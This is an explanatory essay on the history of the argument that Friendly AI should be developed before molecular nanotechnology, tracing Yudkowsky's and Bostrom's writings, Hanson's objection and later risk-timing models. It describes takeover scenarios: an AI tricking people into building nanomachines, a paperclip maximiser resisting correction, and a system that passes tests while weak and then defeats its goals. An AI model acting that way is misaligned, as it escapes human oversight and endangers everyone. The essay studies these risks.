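# Yudkowsky's claim that Friendly AI could reduce other global risks

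## Where the idea came from: the years before 2006

In a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, but that an AI with reliably benevolent goals would help with almost every other danger. He concluded that humanity should face AI before other dangerous technologies, above all molecular nanotechnology.

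This reasoning can be called the "ordering argument": humanity should first face the technology whose success makes the others safer, provided that success with the others does little to make that one safer. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both written versions of it by 2001, before the chapter, and most of the vocabulary dates from the same few years.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A long world war with conventional weapons falls outside this definition because humanity could eventually recover. Such a war is still a global catastrophic risk, a wider class that covers serious harm on a world scale whether or not recovery is possible. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003)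 is the source of the standard definition of superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and scientific creativity. This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue and also the scientific community, which is too loosely joined to count as one intellect.

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's own term. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document of nearly book length, Yudkowsky (2001) used it for AI systems that benefit humans, do not harm them, and remain that way however much they improve themselves. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail as the AI became more capable. The nearest current term is "aligned AI".

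### The rival danger

Molecular nanotechnology means hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. Eric Drexler described them in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and around 2000 many futurists expected them within a decade or two. Drexler was chairman of the Foresight Institute. According to the institute's *Nanotech and AI*, people at its meetings had argued since the first conference over whether nanotechnology or AI would arrive first.

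The feared robots would be the size of bacteria, feed on organic matter and multiply. They could eat the biosphere, poison it or block out the sunlight. Bostrom listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. The accidental release of replicators, popularly called "gray goo", came sixth because careful engineers could design against it. Bostrom offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and did not claim it was precise.

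The weapon was so frightening because it looked easier to build than a defence against it, which would have to be something like an immune system for the whole planet. Building the weapon also required no rare isotopes or large factories, so inspectors would have little to look for. Bostrom thought that even if defences came first, rival states might still race to arm and have strong reasons to strike first.

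### Bostrom's argument of 2002

Bostrom doubted that bans would work, because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and profitable. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal to humanity if the banned technology is a weapon that copies itself in the wild. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Examples include deploying defences against nanotechnology before many independent powers can attack with it, and promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

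Superintelligence fits this policy oddly because it is both dangerous and beneficial. Bostrom granted that it has dangers of its own, but said these were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what." Much depends on that remark, because if the danger is coming anyway, and is equally large whenever it comes, then meeting it early adds no danger and the early benefits are a net gain.

Bostrom named two benefits, advice on policy and faster progress in nanotechnology. Faster progress would bring weapons sooner, but it could also shorten the gap between a weapon and a defence against it, which was his concern. If, to use invented numbers, human researchers needed five years to make a destructive replicator and fifteen to make a working shield, the world would be exposed for ten years. If a superintelligence made all of this research ten times faster, the exposure would last one year,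 even without favouring defence over attack. This benefit assumes that attackers need calendar time to get hold of the weapon and use it.

Bostrom thought that having nanotechnology first, by contrast, "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence." The main exception he allowed involved uploading, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running the same structures on a computer, with memory and personality intact. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so anyone who thinks it important that superintelligence grow out of uploaded humans, rather than a program written from scratch, has a reason to want nanotechnology to come first. Bostrom left open whether superintelligence should develop that way.

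Two other parts of the paper weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom listed superintelligence as only one of several broadly protective technologies, alongside intelligence augmentation (making humans themselves cleverer), information technology and surveillance. He also proposed that if a laboratory produced a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler before anyone had a defence, a coalition of states should restrict its use and monitor everyone closely until the countermeasures were ready, and should use force against states that refused to join. Bostrom thought that in the extreme case this temporary ban would be the only option left, which is hard to reconcile with his view that some people would evade a ban.

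### One gamble or two

Bostrom made the argument more neatly in his 2003 paper. Superintelligence, if feasible, will probably be built eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks whatever else happens. If it comes before nanotechnology and goes well, it can reduce or remove the danger from nanotechnology and many other dangers. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive that and then face the risks of superintelligence as well. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to implement superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

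He gave no figures, but his argument can be put into symbols. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence ends in disaster, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does if it arrives first. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*). If superintelligence comes first, the chance is about 1 − *s*, assuming that a good superintelligence removes the later danger entirely. For example, if *n* is 20% and *s* is 30%, the chance of survival is 56% with nanotechnology first and 70% with superintelligence first.

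But the comparison holds *s* fixed, and hurrying might raise it. If hurrying raises *s* from 30% to 50%, the chance of survival with superintelligence first drops to 50%, which is worse than facing both risks slowly. The break-even point is *s* + *n*(1 − *s*), or 44% in this example, so hurrying improves the odds only if it raises *s* by less than 14 percentage points. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" therefore conflict, and Bostrom did not say in 2003 how to trade one for the other, though his later treatment was more cautious.

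The claim also assumes that one success would be enough, and the paper gives more support for this assumption. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be very powerful, quite possibly without any rival, and thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. He expected it to develop nearly every technology then foreseeable, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He also argued that it would keep its goals, because an agent whose top goal is X will see that switching to Y would make X less likely, and so will not choose to switch. On this reasoning, a superintelligence that starts out friendly would stay friendly, or at least would not deliberately stop being so. A superintelligence with a bad goal would keep that goal too. Bostrom's example was one that turns the Earth into paperclips and resists every attempt to correct it. He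 also warned that builders might make a superintelligence that served only themselves.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had been arguing since the late 1990s that AI should come before nanotechnology, with more alarm and much less worry about the AI. In a mailing-list exchange in late 1998, he said he was hurrying "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." Another member, Billy Brown, replied that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no single group would get far ahead. Brown also distrusted any single being with unlimited power, and thought humanity would be safer if a large community of near-equals held one another in check. The first objection has held up well, since the assemblers were never built. The second challenged a central requirement of the plan, that one very powerful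 mind be trustworthy.

Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: Major Technologies* that nanotechnology's first applications would be "entirely destructive". In another message that year, *Re: Fears of nanotech*, he said he believed, as a matter of engineering, that weapons would be vastly easier to build than shields. In a March 1999 message, he put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at most. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, at least five years before 2020, his most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself past human level. Den Otter (1999), a recipient who quoted the message in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, concluded that the answer was to build a spacecraft and leave. Yudkowsky concluded that he should hurry and stop "being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept", using "Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. A satirical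 forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reproduces that passage at length.

A full strategy, *The Plan to Singularity*, followed on 1 January 2000. In it, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first: about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. He admitted that these numbers were guesses. He thought more money and effort could plausibly bring AI forward by ten years or more, but could not bring uploading forward by thirty, so he set a target of 2010 for AI, or preferably 2005. This reasoning answers Bostrom's exception, which had not yet been published, because Yudkowsky thought uploading would come too late to matter, whatever its merits.

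He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. He considered putting survival stations in space, but the option he rated most effective was to design an AI in advance and run it by brute force on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would supply. The two gambles were therefore not fully separate, because nanotechnology would make AI easier to build.

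Yudkowsky pursued the race through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, now describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". On an early page of its website, also preserved in the satirical post, the institute predicted that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also answered "Yes" to the question of whether an AI of its design would be friendly.

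By June 2001 Yudkowsky had the ordering argument in its general form. He believed AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but *Creating Friendly AI* treated that belief as irrelevant. It argued that success in safely developing AI reduces the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology reduces the risk from AI, and concluded that "Friendly AI is thus the best challenge to confront first." It is hard to say whether he or Bostrom made the argument first. Bostrom had presented an early version of his paper at a Foresight Institute gathering that April, Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's list of dangers, and Bostrom later cited Yudkowsky on friendliness.

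Yudkowsky was more specific than Bostrom about how the help would arrive. In a modest scenario, Friendly AIs of roughly human ability work as researchers who are eager to build defences against nanotechnology but refuse to build the weapons. In a more ambitious scenario, a superintelligence becomes something like an operating system for the solar system and removes the problem altogether by stepping in when anybody tries to harm anybody else. The modest scenario is easier to believe, but it protects the world only if humans and AIs without such scruples cannot build the weapons themselves.

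He also shared Bostrom's doubts about bans. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that humanity "relinquish" such technologies. Yudkowsky replied that computing power would keep growing and would bring AI within reach of states that ignored the ban, then of factions, and finally of a lone hacker. He feared that people would choose a 5% chance of escaping all danger and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk over a certain 20% risk, even though the first option carries a total risk of 85.5%. These numbers are his illustration, and they assume that relinquishment nearly always fails, which Joy would have disputed.

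Yudkowsky also had an argument against waiting, based on computing power. More computing power makes an AI easier to build but does not obviously make a Friendly one easier to build, so over time careless developers gain on careful ones. Combined with the fallback plan of 2000, this argument makes a stronger case than Bostrom's against developing nanotechnology before AI, because a world that survived nanotechnology would have vast computing power and with it a larger *s*.

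### The turn

*Creating Friendly AI* already treated benevolence as something that programmers must design, but not as something very hard to design. Yudkowsky expected even an all-out project to spend at least ten times fewer programmer-hours on friendliness than on the rest of the AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he gave up that estimate in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would really have done. He recalled that even while he feared nanotechnology could kill everyone, he had believed that if humanity lived long enough to reach the Singularity, the result would be too intelligent to go wrong. His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

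MIRI places the change between 2000 and 2003, and says it then moved most of its research to aligning such an AI with human values. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the last step in 2003. Yudkowsky also considered other routes. In a December 2002 message, which a reader quotes beneath the 2008 essay, he said he would like to see research organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement, and would give them his ideas if somebody found at least $100 million a year. He thought that "Moore's Law goes on ticking" and that nobody was paying enough attention.

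This change of mind removed his reason to build AI as fast as possible, but he still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology. That order was now harder to achieve, because AI required a theory that nobody had, while nanotechnology, as far as anyone could tell, was still on its way. In an April 2005 newsletter carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), nanotechnology specialists felt safe calling general-purpose molecular manufacturing likely, but would not say how soon, if ever, a machine would match human thought.

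## What the chapter argued, 2006 to 2008

Yudkowsky set out his revised position in a chapter for a book on global risks. In June 2006 he asked the members of several mailing lists to look for gross mistakes in a draft (Yudkowsky, *Two draft papers*, 2006). The later draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), is dated 31 August. In its introduction, he said he had found no major works on the subject to cite. Bostrom and Cirkovic published the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), alongside others on asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology. The printed version leaves out a long section on making humans more intelligent but otherwise keeps the argument.

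### How a Friendly AI could help

The argument starts with how powerful a superintelligent AI would be, since its power limits both the good and the harm it could do. Yudkowsky thought most people underestimated both because they associate "intelligence" with the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person, when the gap between a human and a mouse is a better guide.

Yudkowsky described three ways to picture an advanced AI. If it resembles a human genius, it patents inventions and makes money on the stock market, and a hostile one is about as dangerous as a hostile genius. If it resembles a civilisation from centuries ahead, it soon has molecular nanotechnology and interstellar travel. If it is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond wolves, people cannot foresee its methods, just as a wolf cannot foresee a gun. He thought the wolf comparison was the closest, but it gives no details, so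 his worked example relies on speed alone.

The fastest human neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel about two million times slower than light. A brain that ran a million times faster is physically possible, and it would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind would find human hands too slow and would look for a faster way to act on the world. Yudkowsky imagined it learning to design proteins that fold into useful shapes, e-mailing the DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, and paying or tricking somebody into mixing the contents of the vials that came back. The proteins would form a crude machine that could take instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and build better machines until the AI had molecular nanotechnology, perhaps within a week of starting.

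He offered this as one route he could think of, and warned that every added detail makes a prediction less likely to come true. DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes in 2020, but this plan requires designing proteins that work together as a machine, which is harder. The argument depends on an AI having some fast way to act on the physical world, but not on this particular route.

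Yudkowsky concluded that a Friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology could presumably solve any problem solvable "either by moving atoms or by creative thinking." He thought even curing cancer was too small an example, because the underlying problem is that nobody can program biological cells, and an AI that solved it would deal with cancer, diabetes and obesity together. His description of solvable problems fits asteroids and pandemics well, but it fits disagreements about what people should want less well, since neither moving atoms nor creative thinking would obviously settle them.

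In the chapter, nanotechnology is both the rival danger and the tool that would make a superintelligence so powerful. If an AI could develop nanotechnology in a week, developing AI first would hardly delay it, but would mean that a Friendly AI had it before rival governments did.

### Why the first AI would have to be Friendly

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a global risk by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough skill, determination and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects. He called unanimous strategies unworkable and thought majoritarian ones took decades of work and some luck. Raising $100 million for a project is hard, but he judged it far easier than changing world politics.

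Which strategy can work for AI depends on what a single AI can do, which people cannot choose. A majoritarian strategy is enough if the first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect humanity from the few that are not. Laws could then require researchers to report how they keep their AIs Friendly, and could penalise those whose AIs do damage. A local strategy would be easy if one Friendly AI, together with human institutions, could hold off any number of hostile ones.

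Yudkowsky planned for a harder case, which he called the first-mover effect, where the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. He assumed that the first AI to cross could wipe out humanity if it was not Friendly, and could stop hostile AIs from appearing or doing harm if it was. One group could then protect everyone, but it would have to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

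He also described a hopeless case, in which a single AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly AIs do, and no AI can stop people from building more. Somebody would eventually build the fatal one, just as someone dealing from a deck of cards eventually deals the ace of clubs. Yudkowsky thought this case was unlikely but gave little reason. He argued that AIs that deliberately stop improving at a fixed level have the same weakness, because they offer no lasting protection unless they can defeat AIs without such a limit or prevent people from building them.

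His main reason for expecting a first mover was that an AI might improve itself, and each improvement might make further ones easier. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The physicists built it slowly, layer by layer, but the reaction became self-sustaining only when each fission caused, on average, at least one more. When that average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI leads to 0.9994 more, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. At 1.0006 the process never stops, so a small, gradual change in an AI could have a sudden effect.

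The analogy assumes the number stays above one. If the easy improvements run out, or later ones need long experiments, the number can fall below one and progress will slow. Yudkowsky also gave examples that do not rely on this feedback. One AI might develop nanotechnology six hours before its rival and use it to disable the rival, or take over the internet's computers first.

Yudkowsky considered sharp jumps in intelligence likely, though he admitted that he could not calculate the odds. He argued for planning for them even if they were unlikely, because an AI that stays Friendly through a sudden leap should also stay Friendly through slow progress. If no leap came, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy, and the earlier work would still be useful. The argument is convincing as engineering but less so as politics, because a group that expects the first AI to decide everything has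 reasons to hurry and keep secrets, and both habits would make it harder to cooperate later.

### Why AI should come before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky applied the same classification to technologies. A single group can speed up a useful technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping it usually takes everyone. (He now calls for stopping AI anyway.) He therefore suggested that people ask which technologies they would like to have first, rather than whether to develop a technology, given their limited ability to change the pace.

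Yudkowsky compared AI and nanotechnology using his 2001 test of whether success with either would help with the other. He still thought AI would help considerably with nanotechnology, where he expected defences to lag behind weapons. He noted that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and that there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. He argued that a Friendly AI could supply the skill that human defenders lack.

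Yudkowsky could not see how nanotechnology would make Friendly AI easier, and he repeated his earlier point that more computing power helps careless builders more than careful ones. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced human intelligence through vast trial and error, without any understanding. He also joked, adapting Moore's law (the steady growth in the power of computer chips), that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months.

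He also described a scenario in which a well-meaning group of governments develops nanotechnology, prevents accidents, builds defences around the world and restricts access to the most dangerous tools. But extremely powerful computers are among the first and seemingly safest products, so they spread. Somebody then uses them to build an AI by brute force that is not Friendly, and humanity dies even though the governments handled nanotechnology almost perfectly.

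Yudkowsky generalised from this case, writing that "a success on Friendly AI should help solve nearly any other problem." He argued that if a technology carries a risk of catastrophe and makes AI neither easier nor harder, people should prefer to face AI first, all else being equal. He counted anything that increases computing power as a net harm, but doubted that restricting supercomputers would do much good, because later laptops match the power of earlier supercomputers.

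Intelligence augmentation complicates this rule. Yudkowsky agreed that more intelligent humans would find Friendly AI easier to build and would help with other technologies too, so by this rule augmentation should come before AI. But he objected that people might not be able to arrange that order.

The draft argues that building an AI would be easier than greatly enhancing a human mind. Yudkowsky's extreme example was uploading a person and then upgrading the copy. Anyone who could do this would already have more than enough computing power for an AI, and probably a better understanding of thought than an AI requires. He compared the idea to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aircraft. He wrote that drugs might make some people a little cleverer, but not cleverer than the best minds alive, and that bigger changes might drive people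 insane.

Yudkowsky then considered whether to leave Friendly AI alone and wait for augmented humans to solve it. He argued that waiting could be fatal if AI proved easier than augmentation, and that working on Friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm if augmentation proved much easier. Waiting would help only if their relative difficulty fell in a narrow range between these cases. He held this view tentatively and said he might change jobs if somebody found an easier and safer technique that was powerful enough. His argument is compatible with pursuing augmentation at the same time, and he has since come to support augmentation more strongly.

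Yudkowsky ends the chapter with a broader reason for wanting superhuman help. If humanity is to last a very long time, it must reduce every serious risk to almost nothing. With a one in 1,000 chance of destruction each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Yudkowsky doubted that human institutions could be reliable enough, since the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided nuclear war, but with some close calls. He suspected that the choice was between "becoming smarter or becoming extinct." This is a reason to want greater intelligence eventually, but it does not show that anyone should hurry. At the same yearly risk, a fifty-year delay would carry about a 5% chance of destruction, which could be worth accepting if the extra time made AI much safer.

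### An example with numbers

The chapter contains no probabilities for any of this, so this illustration reuses the figures invented for Bostrom's argument, a 30% risk from AI and a 20% risk from nanotechnology. This time, a Friendly AI cuts the nanotechnology risk to 2% instead of removing it. The chance of surviving both is then 68.6% (0.70 × 0.98) if AI comes first and, as before, 56% (0.80 × 0.70) if nanotechnology comes first.

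Both products include the factor of 0.70, so facing AI first is the better order however dangerous AI is, as long as it is equally dangerous whenever it comes. Yudkowsky could therefore describe AI as probably the most dangerous risk of all and still want to face it before the others.

That proviso is what "all else being equal" means here, and it may well be false. If people used the extra time to learn how to make AI safe, and this brought its risk below about 14%, it would be better to develop nanotechnology first. The table shows this case and others, again with invented numbers. In every row, a Friendly AI reduces the nanotechnology risk from 20% to 2%.

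| Assumption | AI risk if AI comes first | AI risk if AI comes second | Survival with AI first | Survival with nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting changes nothing | 30% | 30% | 68.6% | 56% |
| Faster computers make AI riskier | 30% | 40% | 68.6% | 48% |
| Waiting makes AI much safer | 30% | 10% | 68.6% | 72% |
| AI is very dangerous and waiting helps somewhat | 70% | 60% | 29.4% | 32% |

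Yudkowsky expected something like the second row, because of what nanotechnology would do to computing. The last row shows that the more pessimistic someone is about AI, the smaller the improvement needed to justify waiting. When the AI risk is 30%, waiting must reduce it by about 16 percentage points to be worthwhile, but when the risk is 70%, about 7 points is enough. This is because a lower chance of surviving AI leaves less for nanotechnology to put at risk.

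### What the chapter does not claim

Yudkowsky saw plausible reasons why Friendly AI might be impossible for humans, and he thought it even more likely that the problem was solvable but nobody would solve it in time. He did not argue that AI is safe on balance, or that anyone was likely to build a Friendly one.

Yudkowsky described two ways to fail at building Friendly AI. One is to aim at the wrong thing, for example by building an AI to impose a political system that its makers wrongly believe will make people happy. The other is to write code that does not do what its makers expect. His example of the second was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to have machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to value it. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

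In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with one kind of neural network. He added that even this kind of network can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face. But Yudkowsky's wider worry was that an AI could pass every test while it was weak, then find ways of satisfying its goal that the tests had never covered.

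He also thought the most powerful techniques of the time were unsuitable for Friendly AI. Users of neural networks, for example, cannot tell how the networks reach decisions. He feared that the field would develop mature methods for building powerful AI and then have to redo decades of work to make it Friendly. Neural networks have since become the basis of all the leading AI systems.

Some summaries overstate what the chapter claimed Friendly AI could do. Yudkowsky said only that it should help with nearly all other problems. Bostrom and Cirkovic came close to his meaning when they wrote in their introduction that friendly superintelligence could remove many of the other risks facing humanity. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, went further and wrote that a Friendly AI might "protect us from all other GCRs" (global catastrophic risks).

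Yudkowsky did not offer Friendly AI as a remedy for the risk from AI itself. If the first superintelligence is hostile, there will be no Friendly AI to stop it, and the only defence he suggested was not to build the hostile one. A Friendly AI that came first might well protect people from later hostile AIs, and the first-mover effect depends on its being able to do so. But somebody would first have to build it, and the difficulty of doing that is what makes AI dangerous.

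### Hanson's objection

The most important early objection came from the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the book's chapter on social collapse and commented on Yudkowsky's draft. Hanson denied that one project was likely to get far enough ahead of the rest of the world to decide the world's future. The two debated in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

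Hanson argued from economic history. Farming and industry each made growth much faster, but no small group kept the gains, because ideas leaked and people traded. He expected AI to follow this pattern. He thought an intelligent system's ability came mostly from a large store of knowledge and many separate skills, and much less from a few brilliant design ideas. If so, a project that exchanged parts and knowledge with others would outpace one that worked alone.

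Yudkowsky replied that an economy is a poor model for a mind that can redesign itself. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans took over the planet, and chimpanzees gained nothing by trade. He also doubted that AI projects with very different designs could easily exchange what their systems had learned. Neither man persuaded the other, and the evidence available in 2008 could not settle the matter because no AI was close to improving itself in the way they were discussing.

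If Hanson is right, the plan to save the world by building one Friendly AI fails, but the ordering argument may still hold in a weaker form. Many AIs of similar ability could still help people build defences. If their help cut the nanotechnology risk in the example from 20% to 10%, developing AI first would give a 63% chance of survival, compared with 56% for nanotechnology first. But without central control, attackers could use the AIs too. If the AIs helped attackers as much as defenders and left the risk at 20%, both orders would give 56%, and there would be no reason to put AI first.

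## How the argument spread and was refined from 2009

After the chapter was published, the Singularity Institute used its argument to explain the institute's work. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that an AI smarter than humans could help people eradicate diseases and "avert long-term nuclear risks". They cited the chapter for the idea of Friendly AI and called developing it the institute's primary approach to reducing AI risk. The paper does not mention nanotechnology, although ten years earlier Yudkowsky had been trying to develop AI before nanotechnology arrived.

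The benefits also served as an argument against Bill Joy's proposal to restrict such technologies. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that these benefits, and the advantage an AI would give its owner over competitors, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. But the same incentives also work against a careful builder, because a rival who skips the work on friendliness has less to do and may finish first. They were aware of this danger and wanted research on how to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. They did not explain how an institute they described as too small to do all the research itself would finish before such a competitor.

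They were more specific about why a Friendly AI might stay Friendly. Nobody could prove from its code that the chess computer Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. Similarly, they hoped for strong guarantees about what an AI would try to do, even after a million changes to its own code, but not about whether it would succeed. This hope is much more plausible for a program written by hand than for a neural network.

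The paper did not estimate the nuclear risk, so it could not show whether that risk was a reason to hurry. Bostrom addressed timing four years later.

### Bostrom's case for taking longer

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a far larger audience. Chapter 14 discusses the order in which powerful technologies should arrive, and a reader's summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes the main passage. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, by deploying countermeasures or settling space. He also expected fewer accidents with new technologies, because a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than humans and better recognise when to take precautions. He still wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, for the reason he had given in 2003, but he no longer thought this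 settled how soon superintelligence should come.

The refinement depends on the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. A step risk comes from making a transition. *State vs. step risk*, an online reference entry, credits the distinction to Bostrom, though it notes that Nick Beckstead had mentioned it in 2013. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody acts to prevent it. The danger of a step does not generally grow with the time the step takes, so there is no general presumption for or against postponing the step.

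Some technologies carry both kinds of risk. Inventing nuclear weapons was a step, but the weapons still exist, and the danger from them has accumulated ever since. Bostrom could treat superintelligence as mainly a step because he expected a successful one to end the dangerous period, an assumption the ordering argument also depends on.

On this view, a delay has a cost and a benefit. Humanity goes on running the background risks that a Friendly AI would have removed, but researchers have longer to make the AI safe. Let *b* be the background risk per year, *T* the length of the delay in years, *s*₀ the chance of disaster if people build the AI now, and *s*ₜ the chance if they build it after the delay. If success with AI ends the background risk, waiting is the better choice when

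(1 − *b*)^*T* × (1 − *s*ₜ) > 1 − *s*₀.

For example, if building AI now carries a 30% risk, humanity has a 70% chance of survival. The table shows how much waiting fifty years would have to lower that risk to be worthwhile.

| Background risk per year | Chance of disaster during the wait | AI risk must fall from 30% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.15% | 29.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 26.4% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 10% |
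| 1% | 39.5% | No reduction is enough |

At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the rate Yudkowsky used as an illustration in his chapter, fifty years of research would justify the delay if it cut the AI risk by four percentage points. At 1% a year, humanity would have only a 60.5% chance of surviving the fifty years, so even a perfectly safe AI at the end would not make up for the wait. In this example, waiting can be worthwhile only if the background risk is below about 0.7% a year. Bostrom judged the background risk to be low compared with the risk from AI, and therefore leaned towards waiting.

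This reckoning counts only the survival of humanity, an approach Bostrom called the impersonal perspective. He contrasted it with a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Most of these people will die within a century unless some new technology saves them, so on this view it is worth taking more risk to get superintelligence early. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post for an online group reading the book, points out, however, that once people have a reasonable chance of very long lives, they too have a great deal to lose in a catastrophe and should be careful about trading safety for speed.

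### Putting figures on the background risk

The philosopher Toby Ord gave some widely used estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the following century at about 1 in 10, assuming that people would make a serious effort to prevent one. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, and from all natural causes together at 1 in 10,000. Ord also favoured differential technological development. His larger plan was for humanity to first reach what he called existential security, where the total risk is low and stays low, and only then take its time deciding what to do with its future.

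*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies these figures to the question of delay. The state risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural causes totals about 0.003% a year (the first row of the table). The author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. These guesses are very uncertain, but on these numbers a year's delay reduces the risk from AI by about 300 times the state risk it adds, and humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

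This result weakens the 2010 paper's appeal to nuclear risk. Preventing a nuclear war could save an enormous number of lives, but Ord's estimate of the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse from nuclear war is too low to justify hurrying a much more dangerous technology.

Most of the case for hurrying therefore comes from other new technologies, as it did when Yudkowsky worried about nanotechnology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* combines Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made risks, including unforeseen ones, into a total of about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. If the 8% built up evenly, it would add a little under 0.1% a year, so a fifty-year wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the AI risk from 30% to about 27%, or from Ord's 10% to about 6%.

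The risk would probably not build up evenly. The arrival of a machine that makes dangerous viruses cheap to produce might sharply raise the yearly risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) treat state risk and transition risk separately in an economic model. They describe a common view that technology has been increasing the danger and that humanity must now either secure its future or perish. On this view, the next fifty years may not be as safe as the last fifty.

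The 2022 paper also includes a rule to hurry if a year without superintelligence adds more than about 1% of risk. On the paper's own assumptions, this threshold is too low. If AI has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, half of the background risk falls on futures that AI would have destroyed anyway. Waiting one year raises the chance of surviving AI from 50% to 51%, so the background risk would have to be nearly 2% to cancel the gain. The correction favours delay, and it matters more the more dangerous AI is.

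The paper calls developing AI before the other technologies "reordering", and objects that speeding up AI to do this uses up time that safety research needs. Slowing the other technologies instead would produce the same order. This would be better if it were possible, but it requires the international cooperation that Yudkowsky thought nobody could rely on.

Seth Baum, who had reviewed *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2009, discussed the wider problem of technologies that could greatly improve the human condition but might fail so badly that civilisation would not survive in *The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014). Besides AI, his examples included stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere. He argued that whether to take the risk depends on how bad the failure might be and what life would be like without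 the technology. He also listed technologies that pose no such dilemma, including nuclear fusion power. This limits the ordering argument, because a danger is a weaker reason to gamble on AI if people can reduce it by safer means, as they can for many asteroids with telescopes and spacecraft.

### Could the background risk be much higher?

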